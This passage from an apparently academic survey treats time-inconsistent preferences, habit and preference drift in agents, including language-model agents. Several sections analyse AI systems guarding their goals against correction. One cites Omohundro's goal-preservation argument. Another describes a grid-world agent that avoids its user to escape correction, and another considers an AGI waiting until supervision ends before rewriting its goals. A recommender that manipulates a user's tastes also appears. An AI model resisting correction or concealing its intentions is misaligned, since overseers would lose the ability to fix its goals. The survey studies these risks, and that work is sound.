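Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom, called sequential consistency, that the mother violates. Let C be a set of possible histories with their probabilities, and let C[h → A] be the same set with A in place of whatever followed the history h. The axiom is

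hA ≻ hB if and only if C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B]

Under sequential consistency, if A is the better continuation when h is only one possibility, it is still better when h is certain. The ranking of continuations can depend on h, but not on other histories that might have happened. For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a stronger condition, under which the ranking can't depend on h either. The diner and Pitis's procrastinator satisfy sequential consistency but violate the stronger condition. Machina's version of the investor violates both.

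Agents that maximize one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another can also violate sequential consistency. Suppose a driver wants to save as much time as possible but won't accept an average of more than half a speeding ticket per trip. Traffic is equally likely to be light or heavy. The driver needs to speed only in heavy traffic, and speeding always leads to one ticket. Before the driver knows what traffic is like, the plan to speed if it is heavy averages half a ticket, which is within the limit. Once the driver learns that traffic is heavy, the same plan averages one ticket, so the driver abandons it.

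Bowling and colleagues note that independence implies sequential consistency, but they think sequential consistency is much harder to reject. But the mother seems to have a good reason to reject it. She would toss again if the coin had been certain to favour her daughter, but not if a fair coin had given the same result. Including the fairness of the toss in the history saves the axiom. That is reasonable for her because she cares about fairness for its own sake. It is less convincing for an investor who cares about risk only because of the money, since after heads nobody gains anything from the $4 the investor gives up.

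### Keeping a plan because one made it

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defends resolute choice. He argues that an agent may keep to a plan because following it through works out better than reconsidering at every step, and uses fewer resources than binding itself to the plan. His argument doesn't depend on past risks retaining any value.

The example of the two drinkers supports his view. When each self decides alone, they drink on both nights, though both would rather abstain on both. A resolute agent abstains, so it does better by both selves' standards without outside help.

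The weakest premise is that the benefits of adopting a plan are a reason to carry it out. By the second night, the second self has already benefited from the first night's abstinence and would gain another 0.1 by drinking. McClennen can reply that an agent persuaded by this reasoning on the second night would be persuaded on the first night too, and would end up with the worse result. This is a strong argument for being an agent that keeps its plans, but Strotz and the defenders of resoluteness disagree about whether it also makes abstaining rational on the second night.

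The argument is weaker for the potential addict. Quitting as planned is best by its initial tastes, but the later self gives up 3 by its own tastes and gets nothing in return. The later self needs another reason to follow its earlier tastes.

A resolute agent also needs a record of its plan, and what it records affects whether it can adapt when circumstances change. If the addict fell ill and the drug became a useful medicine, an addict who had recorded only "quit after the first dose" would quit anyway, while one who had recorded their initial tastes could work out that they should now continue.

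This suggests that the agent should change its plan if new information would have led its earlier self to plan differently. An illness meets this condition, but a craving that the earlier self foresaw does not.

### When the first plan was a mistake

The rule works well if the mistake was about the facts. Suppose the procrastinator learns on day 2 that a day of work is worth only 0.1. Under the first self's weights, playing is now better than working on day 2 (0.25 versus 0.09) and day 3 (0.13 versus 0.08), and working is better from day 4 on. Under the same weights, this revised plan is worth 1.60, compared with 1.40 for the original plan of working from day 2.

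The rule works badly if the standards themselves were mistaken. The three-step addict with a rolling horizon planned to keep taking the drug when the health cost still lay beyond its horizon, but it wants to quit once it counts that cost. It knew about the cost all along, so it has learned nothing new and, under the rule, must continue. The resolute agent therefore does worse than a naive one that changes its mind.

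Pitis similarly objects to consistency over long periods, because it lets the first self's preferences decide everything that follows. Treating all selves equally isn't a complete solution either. The procrastinator's best fixed policy would then be to work every day, which is worth 3.00, but playing on the first day would benefit the first self without harming the others.

As one compromise, Pitis proposes resetting the weights every N steps. The first self loses little because it cares little about the distant future. If it plays once and then works for 30 days, it already gets 3.09, whatever happens afterwards. But the procrastinator would then take a day off every N days.

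Pitis prefers a gradual version, called historical discounting. After each step, the agent updates its weights by

y_i ← ηy_i δ_i/δ_Σ + (1 − η)w_i

where w_i is the weight that the present self would choose and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the first plan stays in force forever, and at η = 0, each self starts afresh. With δ_Σ = 0.9, the procrastinator plays once and then works forever if η is above 0.9. If η is 0.6 or less, it never starts working.

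Pitis tested this on a procrastinator whose preferences change over the first ten steps. After that, it values a day of play only if it hasn't played in the previous nine days.

| η | Best plan | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.163 |
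| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.95, the first self gets almost everything it wanted, and later selves eventually get the occasional play that they want.

However, historical discounting gives new preferences more weight over time, whether they are improvements or temptations. Suppose the original two-step addict gives its initial tastes a weight of η and its changed tastes a weight of 1 − η. It values continuing at 1 − 4η and quitting at −2 + 2η, so it quits only if η is above 0.5. Under the same rule, the short-sighted addict gives the health cost a weight of 1 − η. It values continuing at 1 − 4(1 − η) and quitting at −2, so it quits only if η is below 0.25. No single value of η makes both addicts quit, so the agent would need some other way to tell improvements from temptations.

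## Whether an agent protects its present reward function or lets it change

Historical discounting introduces new tastes gradually, but an agent that foresees a change in its tastes can also try to prevent it. The potential addict can do this only by abstaining from the drug. A computer program may be able to do it more directly, by editing its own code or avoiding the people who would edit it.

### The argument for keeping one's goals

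Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores outcomes, so it does the same job here as a reward function. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent foresees that its reward function may change, and that its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then.
2. It judges those later actions by the function it has now.
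3. Actions that follow a different function will do worse by the present one.
4. The agent can prevent the change at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to keep its reward function, whatever that function rewards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk based on the paper, uses the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Even a much milder change can give the agent a reason to resist. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, describes a chess robot that would resist learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

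Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, defend the second premise with the example of a machine that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can handle more or less any kind of task.) To decide, the machine must compare the two goals, and it can compare them only by how many paperclips pursuing each would produce.

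This premise amounts to current-reward evaluation, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose someone offers the potential addict a pill that keeps its tastes as they are now. Like the device that forces it to quit, the pill is worth up to 2 to a sophisticated agent with current-reward evaluation. An agent with real-time-reward evaluation would give up as much as 1 in reward to avoid the pill, because the pill would reduce its total reward from 3 to 2. This agent has no reason to keep its present tastes for their own sake, since it gets more reward from whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

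Omohundro recognizes a related problem. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter can raise that number without playing, which would gain it nothing if its goal were to win actual games.

Even an agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function will let that function change if protecting it would mean giving up more reward than it saves. If the first dose were worth 4 instead of 2, the sophisticated addict would take it, knowing that its tastes would change and that it would then continue, because the total of 4 − 3 = 1 is still more than the 0 it would get by abstaining.

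Omohundro also allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards it for every moment its stored function has the value zero. If its function takes up a lot of memory, it might delete parts it doesn't expect to use. Or it might add a taste for revenge and show this to its enemies so that they believe its threats.

Miller and colleagues use the case of threats and promises to explain why an agent might change its reward function when it could apparently keep the function and just behave in whatever way scores better by it. They argue that other agents may be able to observe the function, at least in part, and react to it. For example, a machine that values only paperclips might change itself so that it really does care about its programmers, because they would otherwise switch it off and it would make no more paperclips.

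### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test Omohundro's argument in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond should be +1 and Θ_rock −1, but the agent starts with both signs reversed. If it passes the user, who stands near its starting square, the user corrects both signs. The grid also has two squares that each flip one of the signs when the agent steps on them.

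Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks, and an agent moves everything it wants into the goal area. Three kinds of agent behave as follows.

| Agent | What it does | Reward per step at the end | Same result by the user's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sets both signs to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward, sophisticated | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
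| Current reward, naive | Passes the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues call the sophisticated agent "TI-considering" and the naive one "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency. The sophisticated agent foresees that after a correction it would collect the diamond and leave the rocks. Under its present reward function, that is worth −1 a step instead of 2, so it walks round the user to avoid being corrected. As Omohundro's argument predicts, the agent protects its present reward function, even though that function was wrong from the start.

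The naive agent plans as if it will keep collecting rocks whatever happens to the signs, so it sees no reason to take a detour. It accepts correction only because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour, and it wouldn't seek correction.

The naive agent has drawbacks. If the correction comes late, it may already have pushed rocks into the goal area and have to remove them to make room for the diamond. It also does nothing to prevent accidents, so if one of the special squares lay on its shortest route, it would cross that square and flip a sign. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

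The training method may affect whether an agent is naive or sophisticated. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may produce naive agents, because it updates its values as if the program will always take the action that now looks best. Some versions of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the action the program actually takes next, may produce sophisticated ones.

An agent can also plan for correction without resisting it if it treats the correction as evidence. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that assumes there is one intended reward function, which it doesn't know, and learns about it from the user's feedback. A correction then changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal. In the grid world, an agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. But the agent might interrogate the user to get more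 information. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative if its assumptions about what the feedback means are wrong.

Another of their designs uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent then can't change its target by influencing the user. But it may also ignore a good correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

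### When the agent's own habits change its reward

Everitt and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is state-based, meaning that the reward at a future step depends on the state at that step and not on which function the agent has by then.
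- It is uninformative, meaning that it gives no clue to what will happen next beyond what the state and action already give.

For the naive agent, the first two assumptions are enough to rule out any reason to influence the function at all.

The reward function in the grid world changes when the agent visits a particular square, while an agent with habits changes its reward function through the actions it takes to earn reward. Whether the assumptions still hold depends on the habit and on how the agent evaluates its plans.

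Under current-reward evaluation, the potential addict's function is state-based, because the agent values continuing at −3 whatever its tastes are by then. Under real-time-reward evaluation, the function is not state-based, because the value of continuing depends on whether the agent has acquired the habit. It is also not state-based for someone who dislikes being addicted, regardless of what the addiction makes them do.

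Bodily habits are often not private. Lung damage from cigarettes doesn't in itself violate the assumption, because it is caused by smoking rather than by the taste for it. But if the craving keeps the smoker awake, or an employer notices it, the smoker has a reason to get rid of it other than preserving old preferences. The diner's boredom with pizza is more likely to be private.

A habit is informative if the agent can learn something new from its strength. Suppose some people are especially sensitive to nicotine, so they both crave it more and suffer more harm from it. A smoker could then judge from the strength of their craving how much smoking harms them, and someone might even try a cigarette partly to find out. In the habit models discussed earlier, the agent already knows how its actions determine its habit stock, so it learns nothing new from the habit's strength.

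Even if all three assumptions hold, preserving a preference may conflict with acting on it. The agent in the grid world avoids this conflict because it can walk round the user and still collect its rocks. A diner that ate pasta last night values pizza at 3 and pasta at 0, but it can keep these tastes only by eating pasta again. By its present tastes, pizza then pasta and pasta then pizza are each worth 3 over two nights, so it gains nothing by protecting its taste for pizza.

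When an agent forms habits, acting on a preference strengthens it. The greedy agent that has settled on action A preserves its preference for A each time it chooses A, without planning to. An agent that repeats what it already likes may therefore look as if it is protecting its reward function when it is only forming a habit.

### Changing someone else's tastes

The same formal question arises when one agent acts and another's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process to model an AI system that serves a person. The process adds a set of possible tastes to the usual states and actions, and its transition rule determines both the next state and the next tastes. If the agent that acts is also the one whose tastes change, the same model describes habit or satiation.

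In the conspiracy theory example, a man called Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the recommendation system shows him conspiracy content. If the system leaves him alone, he keeps his original tastes or returns to them.

| The system's action | Reward by Bob's original tastes | Reward by his influenced tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Leave Bob alone | 10 | −100 |

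Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total real-time reward of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 once and then 100 nine times, for a total of 800. Influencing him is worse over two steps (0 against 20) but better over three (100 against 30).

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's tastes can change only once. If some plan earns more per step in the long run after the change than any plan earns without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change, as long as its horizon is long enough. The patient agent that switches from A to B causes such a change in itself, accepting lower rewards for a while to acquire a more rewarding habit.

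Shortening the horizon would stop the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it doesn't always help. A news service that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes readers trust it less later. A longer horizon would reveal this loss of trust.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that −100 is too small a penalty if the influence is as bad as it seems. Over ten steps, Bob would have to rate his first exposure below −800 for the system not to influence him. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the original Bob can make his ratings more extreme to get his way, the influenced Bob can do the same, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding up the rewards makes sense only if both sets of tastes can be measured on a common scale, and whether such a scale exists is disputed.

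### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the system. Each specifies which tastes count among those Bob has had, will have or could have. The table covers the case where he starts with his original tastes and the system acts for at least three steps.

| Objective | Tastes used to judge each step | Best plan for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Influence | Invites influence |
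| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influence | Invites influence, even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave alone | Locks in his first tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave alone | Rules out help in improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | Leave alone | Often ends in inaction |
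| Myopic reward | Those he has now, counting only the present step | Leave alone | Ignores later harm, and can lock in his present tastes |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set throughout | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All possible sets | Leave alone | Often ends in inaction |

Under ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), a plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every possible set of tastes. Among the acceptable plans, the system picks one that it can't improve by one set of tastes without making it worse by another. By Bob's original tastes, any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than none, so the only acceptable plan is to leave him alone.

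Lock-in is a problem if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. To maximize initial reward, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, against his wishes at the time.

The initial-reward objective can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate it if he became one. A system that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his real-time reward is −10 per step. The natural-shifts and myopic objectives have the same result, while the real-time objective does not make him a poet. Since the real-time objective protects this man but harms Bob, neither example is enough to rank the objectives in general.

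Another example involves a habit in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup requires three onions and one plate. In addition to the score, the person gets a reward of θ for delivering an onion and 1 − θ for delivering a plate. Each onion delivered moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate delivered halves θ.

Suppose the person starts at θ = 0 and so enjoys delivering only plates. For each soup, delivering the plate gives them a reward of 1. If they deliver the onions instead, the first three give 0, 0.5 and 0.75, a total of 1.25, and the next three give a total of 2.78. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person takes up onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward has a reason to block the onions, because the person might start to enjoy delivering them. It has this reason even when delivering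 an onion would be easy and would raise the score.

Several of these objectives also apply to the potential addict, for whom doing nothing means abstaining. With real-time or myopic reward, the agent tries the drug and continues. With initial reward or natural shifts, it tries the drug and quits. With constrained real-time reward, it abstains, since trying the drug would change its tastes. In Bob's case, a recommendation system can keep using his original tastes after he has lost them, because they are stored outside him. The addict can keep using its original tastes only if it records them and still acts on that record after its tastes change.

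### Consistency against correction

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, urge anyone who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one. They argue that a time-inconsistent AGI is much harder to predict, and that its values, which designers want to match humanity's, wouldn't even match those of its own future self.

Miller and Yampolskiy describe three ways an AGI could become inconsistent. Its designers could choose an inconsistent function, it could acquire one from human preferences, or one could emerge unpredictably from its code. In the last case, they think inconsistency is almost certain, because most ways of discounting the future produce it. But the number of possible formulas is weak evidence of how likely each one is to emerge. For example, standard reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy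 also note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 5 per cent a year, its δ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95.

An inconsistent AGI might also repair itself. Suppose it uses weights of 1/(1 + t) and will have to choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To prevent this, it could change its weights on Monday to

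1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two values are again 8 and 10, and the AGI waits as planned. Miller and Yampolskiy see this as a case of changing a utility function to influence other agents, where the other agents are the AGI's own later selves.

They give six reasons why an AGI might not repair itself, at least at first:

- Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
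- It may dislike changing itself, or the change may conflict with another of its goals.
- It may have other ways to control its later self, such as leaving that self with less intelligence or worse information so that it defers to the earlier plan.
- It may wait until people no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite its own goals.
- It may have more urgent things to do, since the expansion of the universe puts some resources permanently out of reach with every moment of delay.
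- It may lack a reliable clock for counting m, because time passes more slowly for an agent that travels near the speed of light or close to a black hole.

The last two are unlikely. The fourth matters more for anyone testing such a system, because an AGI that leaves its goals alone under supervision may be waiting to change them until the supervision ends.

Miller and Yampolskiy discuss discounting, but a similar repair would work for changing tastes. The potential addict could store its initial tastes and keep judging by them, which would make it consistent but harder to correct. If a user later changed the reward function of a program repaired this way, the program would keep using its stored copy, so in the grid world it would collect rocks for ever.

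They also argue that an agent can't approve of future preferences that differ from its present ones, because if it did, they would already be its present preferences. This is plausible for an agent that is certain what it wants, but an agent that thinks its reward function may be wrong can prefer to let a better-informed later self decide. One example is Everitt and colleagues' agent that learns from the user, whose goal stays the same throughout.

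Consistency therefore doesn't determine how an agent responds to correction.

| Agent | Time-consistent? | Response to correction by a user |
|---|---|---|
| Learns one intended function | Yes | Seeks it, if it trusts the user |
| Real-time reward | Yes | Seeks or avoids it, depending on which brings more reward |
| Stored initial function | Yes | Ignores it, or avoids it if the user could change the stored copy |
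| Current reward, sophisticated | Only if its function stays the same | Avoids it if it would lead to worse choices by the present function |
| Current reward, naive | Only if its function stays the same | Neither seeks nor avoids it |

The learning agent has the best combination of properties, but it must correctly judge which changes to its reward function are evidence of what it should value. A user's correction in the grid world is evidence of what the user wants, but a craving for a second cigarette is poor evidence that smoking was a good idea, because the first cigarette would cause the craving even if smoking were a bad idea.

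A designer might therefore try to build an agent that accepts changes to its reward function from its user but not changes caused by its own behaviour. This works only if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the user. The recommendation system in Carroll and colleagues' example changes its user, Bob, without directly altering its own reward function, and Bob then rewards it for showing him more conspiracy theories.

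## What has been measured in language-model agents

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. A developer can use one as an agent by giving it a task description, a list of possible actions and a record of what has happened so far, which together form the model's context. The model then writes its next action. Because the record includes the agent's own earlier actions, past behaviour can influence later behaviour even if the program itself does not change.

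A language-model agent that keeps repeating an action may have come to value it more, as a smoker does with cigarettes. That change in what it values would be preference drift. The agent may also be copying the pattern in its record of past actions, or planning badly and missing a better option, but neither of these is preference drift.

### What repeated choices can reveal

Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences from its choices. Their program considers many possible agents, with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and degrees of foresight, and gives more weight to those more likely to make the observed choices. If a naive agent sets out for a vegetarian café but stops for donuts, the program infers that the agent values the café more, since it would not have set out otherwise, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

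Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for such walks, after showing them two earlier trips to the café. People rated temptation highest. Another explanation was that the agent wanted variety, which the program couldn't have inferred because it gives each restaurant a fixed value. If an agent were simply tired of the café, the program would have to attribute its choice to temptation, noise or a false belief.

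More data doesn't always help an observer. Skalse and Abate study an observer who knows the environment, the agent's discount function and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, and who sees exactly how often the agent chooses each action. In the gym example, the two agents below are both naive and use the same hyperbolic weights as before. The second column of numbers is illustrative.

| | Wants to get fit | Likes being a member |
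|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Outside: advantage of joining over going home | 1 | 1 |
| Inside: advantage of exercising over going home | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan for a consistent agent with δ = 0.9 | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

Both agents usually join and then go home, with the same probabilities at each step, so their behavior in this gym doesn't show which one abandoned its plan and which carried it out.

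Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost every environment where the agent's run has a limited length, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but would lead a consistent agent to act differently. The exception is when the consistent agent gives the next step the same relative weight as the observed agent does.

An observer can learn more by changing the choices on offer. Suppose the agents, while still outside the gym, had to choose between a membership with compulsory exercise and one that bars them from exercising. The agent that wants to get fit values these at 1 and −1, and the one that likes being a member values them at 0.67 and 1, so they would choose differently. Comparing a binding choice made in advance with a free choice made later therefore reveals much more than watching free choices alone. This is easier with language models than with people,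 because an experimenter can restart a model from the same context and offer it a different choice.

### Repetition and planning in three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model values from how it chooses. They give each action a score of

gQ(a) + b if a was the previous action, and gQ(a) otherwise

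Here Q(a) is the value of action a, including its later consequences, and g determines how reliably the model picks better actions. The repetition bias b favours repeating the last action when b is positive and switching when b is negative. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its score.

The full rule also has a discount factor δ for later rounds, a probability ω that the model considers only the present round, and a lapse rate that allows for completely random choices. An agent that plans the whole game in one round and looks only at the present in the next can abandon its plan without learning anything new, so a positive ω could produce time inconsistency even if the agent's tastes are fixed.

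If g = 20 and b = 2, the model is about seven times as likely to repeat its last action as to take an equally good alternative. For a player who cares only about its own earnings, an extra payment of one token for repeating would have the same effect on a single choice.

A habit and a repetition bias affect plans differently. An agent that finds repetition rewarding would take that reward into account when choosing which action to start repeating. Abels and colleagues leave the repetition term b out of the calculation of future value, so repetition in their model is a behavioral tendency rather than a preference. They don't test the alternative, in which repetition is itself rewarding.

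Researchers tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in games that lasted up to five rounds. In a public goods game, contributing costs a player more than it returns to them but benefits the other player. In a collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose money if they contribute too little. In a common-pool resource game, both players harvest a shared stock that can run out. The other player was a script, and the model was given its rule. The researchers drew 500 scenarios for each game and ran each model through them with no persona and with each of 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment.

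The full rule predicted choices in new scenarios better than a rule that took its preferences from the persona's instructions and fitted only the behavioural parameters. The improvement was statistically significant on all six accuracy measures in every game. A rule that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning also predicted choices less accurately than the full rule on most measures, so imperfect choice accounts for part of these models' behaviour.

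Abels and colleagues don't report the fitted values of b or ω, and they don't test the effect of removing the repetition bias alone, so their results don't show how strongly the models repeat themselves or whether repetition matters more than short-sighted planning. They also assume that preferences stay fixed during a game. If a model's preferences did drift, the drift would probably appear in the fit as an effect of one of the other parameters.

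The clearest difference was between standard questionnaire-style tasks, where models without a persona gave their own and another person's payoff about equal weight, and the games, where they gave the other player's payoff almost no weight. This gap is sensitivity to how the choice is presented, in a broad sense that includes the kind of task as well as the wording. Difficulty with planning ahead can't fully explain the gap, because it remained in the last round. It isn't drift either, because each game started with a fresh context.

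The personas changed behaviour in roughly the intended way. Across the three games, correlations between intended and inferred preferences ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. The persona that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Its average inferred weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

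Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming the persona's intended preferences and perfect planning did. This is evidence of fairly stable tendencies, although the fitted rule transfers preferences and habits of choice together.

### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models a set of 960 investment prompts. Each offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month option could meet it, however patient the model was.

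The researchers focused on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. With these deadlines, it chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, so the near-even split doesn't necessarily mean it was indifferent. Changing the size of the reward or the labels on the options made almost no difference.

Only some of the strongest commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, met the deadline in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. High accuracy over one range of deadlines therefore doesn't show that a model weighs time correctly in general.

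It is less clear how stable the choices are without a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the small Qwen model's preference survived a change in the order of the options. But in an appendix they describe choices without a deadline as following a rule based on position, which seems to conflict with that finding.

The small model made mistakes because it didn't reliably use the information it had about the deadline. When the researchers examined its internal activity, they found that it represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed pattern to this activity multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4.

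Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the models they tested were more patient than people on a separate questionnaire. They estimated the hyperbolic discount rate κ at about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models. At 0.013, a reward 30 days away keeps 72 per cent of its value, while at 0.003 it keeps 92 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

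A low κ doesn't show that a model is time-consistent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that nobody has established whether hyperbolic discounting fits language models. To test for a preference reversal, an experimenter would have to offer the same two sums at different delays from the present, keeping the interval between them fixed.

Instructions can also change a model's apparent patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's choices differ between prompts that encourage a focus on the future and prompts that encourage a focus on the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented. This sensitivity to wording is useful, since an assistant should respond when a user says how patient they are.

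### Goal drift over long tasks

Single questions can't show whether an agent changes as it acts. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied longer tasks, in which a model managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but was never directly instructed to change its goal.

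The goal drift score is the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A model that invests 80 per cent in line with its goal when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. Negative scores count as zero. The researchers ran each test 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

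| Assigned goal | Competing goal | Drift scores with a simple statement of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | Minimize emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimize emissions | Maximize profit | 0.25 to 0.37 |

All four models drifted in both directions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the models were told that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other. With additional software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

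These scores measure drift in behaviour, not whether a model came to value lower emissions more than profit. They aren't clear evidence of time inconsistency, because the emails gave the model new information. A fund manager whose investors keep asking for lower emissions might reasonably conclude that the original instructions were out of date.

Another test by Arike and colleagues is closer to habit. They told each model to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards its main goal of reducing emissions, and then to switch back. All four models drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. Some of this drift came from inaction, when a model failed to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier, despite instructions to sell them.

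The models were less likely to stop profit-seeking after a longer phase of it, much as people who have smoked for longer find it harder to quit. But nothing in this experiment made profit-seeking more rewarding with practice. A longer phase also left more examples of profit-seeking in the context. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with the models' growing tendency to match patterns as the context became longer, which suggests copying but doesn't establish it as the cause.

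*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides more direct evidence for copying. It uses a similar trading simulation with newer models, which usually kept to their goal under pressure. But when they took over a context in which a weaker model had already drifted, they often continued the drift. The newer models hadn't made the earlier choices, so they couldn't have acquired a taste by making them. The record was enough to make them drift, either because they copied it or because they took it as evidence of what their task required.

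In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues ran a simpler test with bandit problems. They gave language models histories in which one action appeared more often than the others. The smallest model tended to choose the most frequent action even when its rewards were poor. A larger one mostly avoided this frequency bias but still explored too little. The smallest model's bias is also drift in behaviour, because its choices depended on how often an action had been taken rather than how well it had turned out.

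### An experiment with rewards that depend on past actions

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reward that depends on the model's own past actions. The common-pool game comes closest, because in some scenarios the return on harvesting falls as the stock shrinks. With one combination of Abels and colleagues' settings, the stock starts at 25 and regrows by 5 each round, and the other player always puts in 5 units of effort. A model that also puts in 5 earns 18 tokens in the first round and 13.4 in the second, so repeating the action has made it less rewarding, as with satiation.

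With two rounds of this game to play, a self-interested player who considers only the present round puts in 6 or 7 units in the first, while one who plans for both puts in 4 or 5. But the other player also uses up the stock, and Abels and colleagues analyse these scenarios together with ones in which the return doesn't depend on the stock. Their results therefore don't show how this dependence alone changes a model's choices.

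A more direct experiment could use the habit example, in which action B gives more reward than action A once the agent is used to B. The experiment would give the model the exact rewards and a history of choosing only A. Without discounting, switching permanently to B gives more total reward than staying with A if at least 25 steps remain. A second task could use the satiation example with a good and a poor action, at full fatigue. The three explanations for repeating an action then predict different choices.

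| How the model chooses | Habit, 15 steps left | Habit, 40 steps left | Satiation, after using only the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to the end | A | B | Poor action |
| Considers only the next reward | A | A | Poor action |
| Copies its record | A | A | Good action |

The experimenter could also give another copy of the model the current shares as numbers, without the list of past actions. The shares are all it needs to predict its rewards. If the two copies' choices differed by more than rewording the prompt or reordering the options would cause, the list itself would be influencing the choice.

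To test for time inconsistency, the experimenter would describe a series of actions to the model and ask which of two plans it would prefer to follow afterwards. The model would then carry out the actions and choose between the same plans. A control group would take the same actions for fixed rewards. If reversals were more common when rewards depended on past actions, the longer context alone couldn't explain the difference. The experimenter could also let the model give up points to fix its later choice in advance, which a sophisticated agent would do if it foresaw a reversal.

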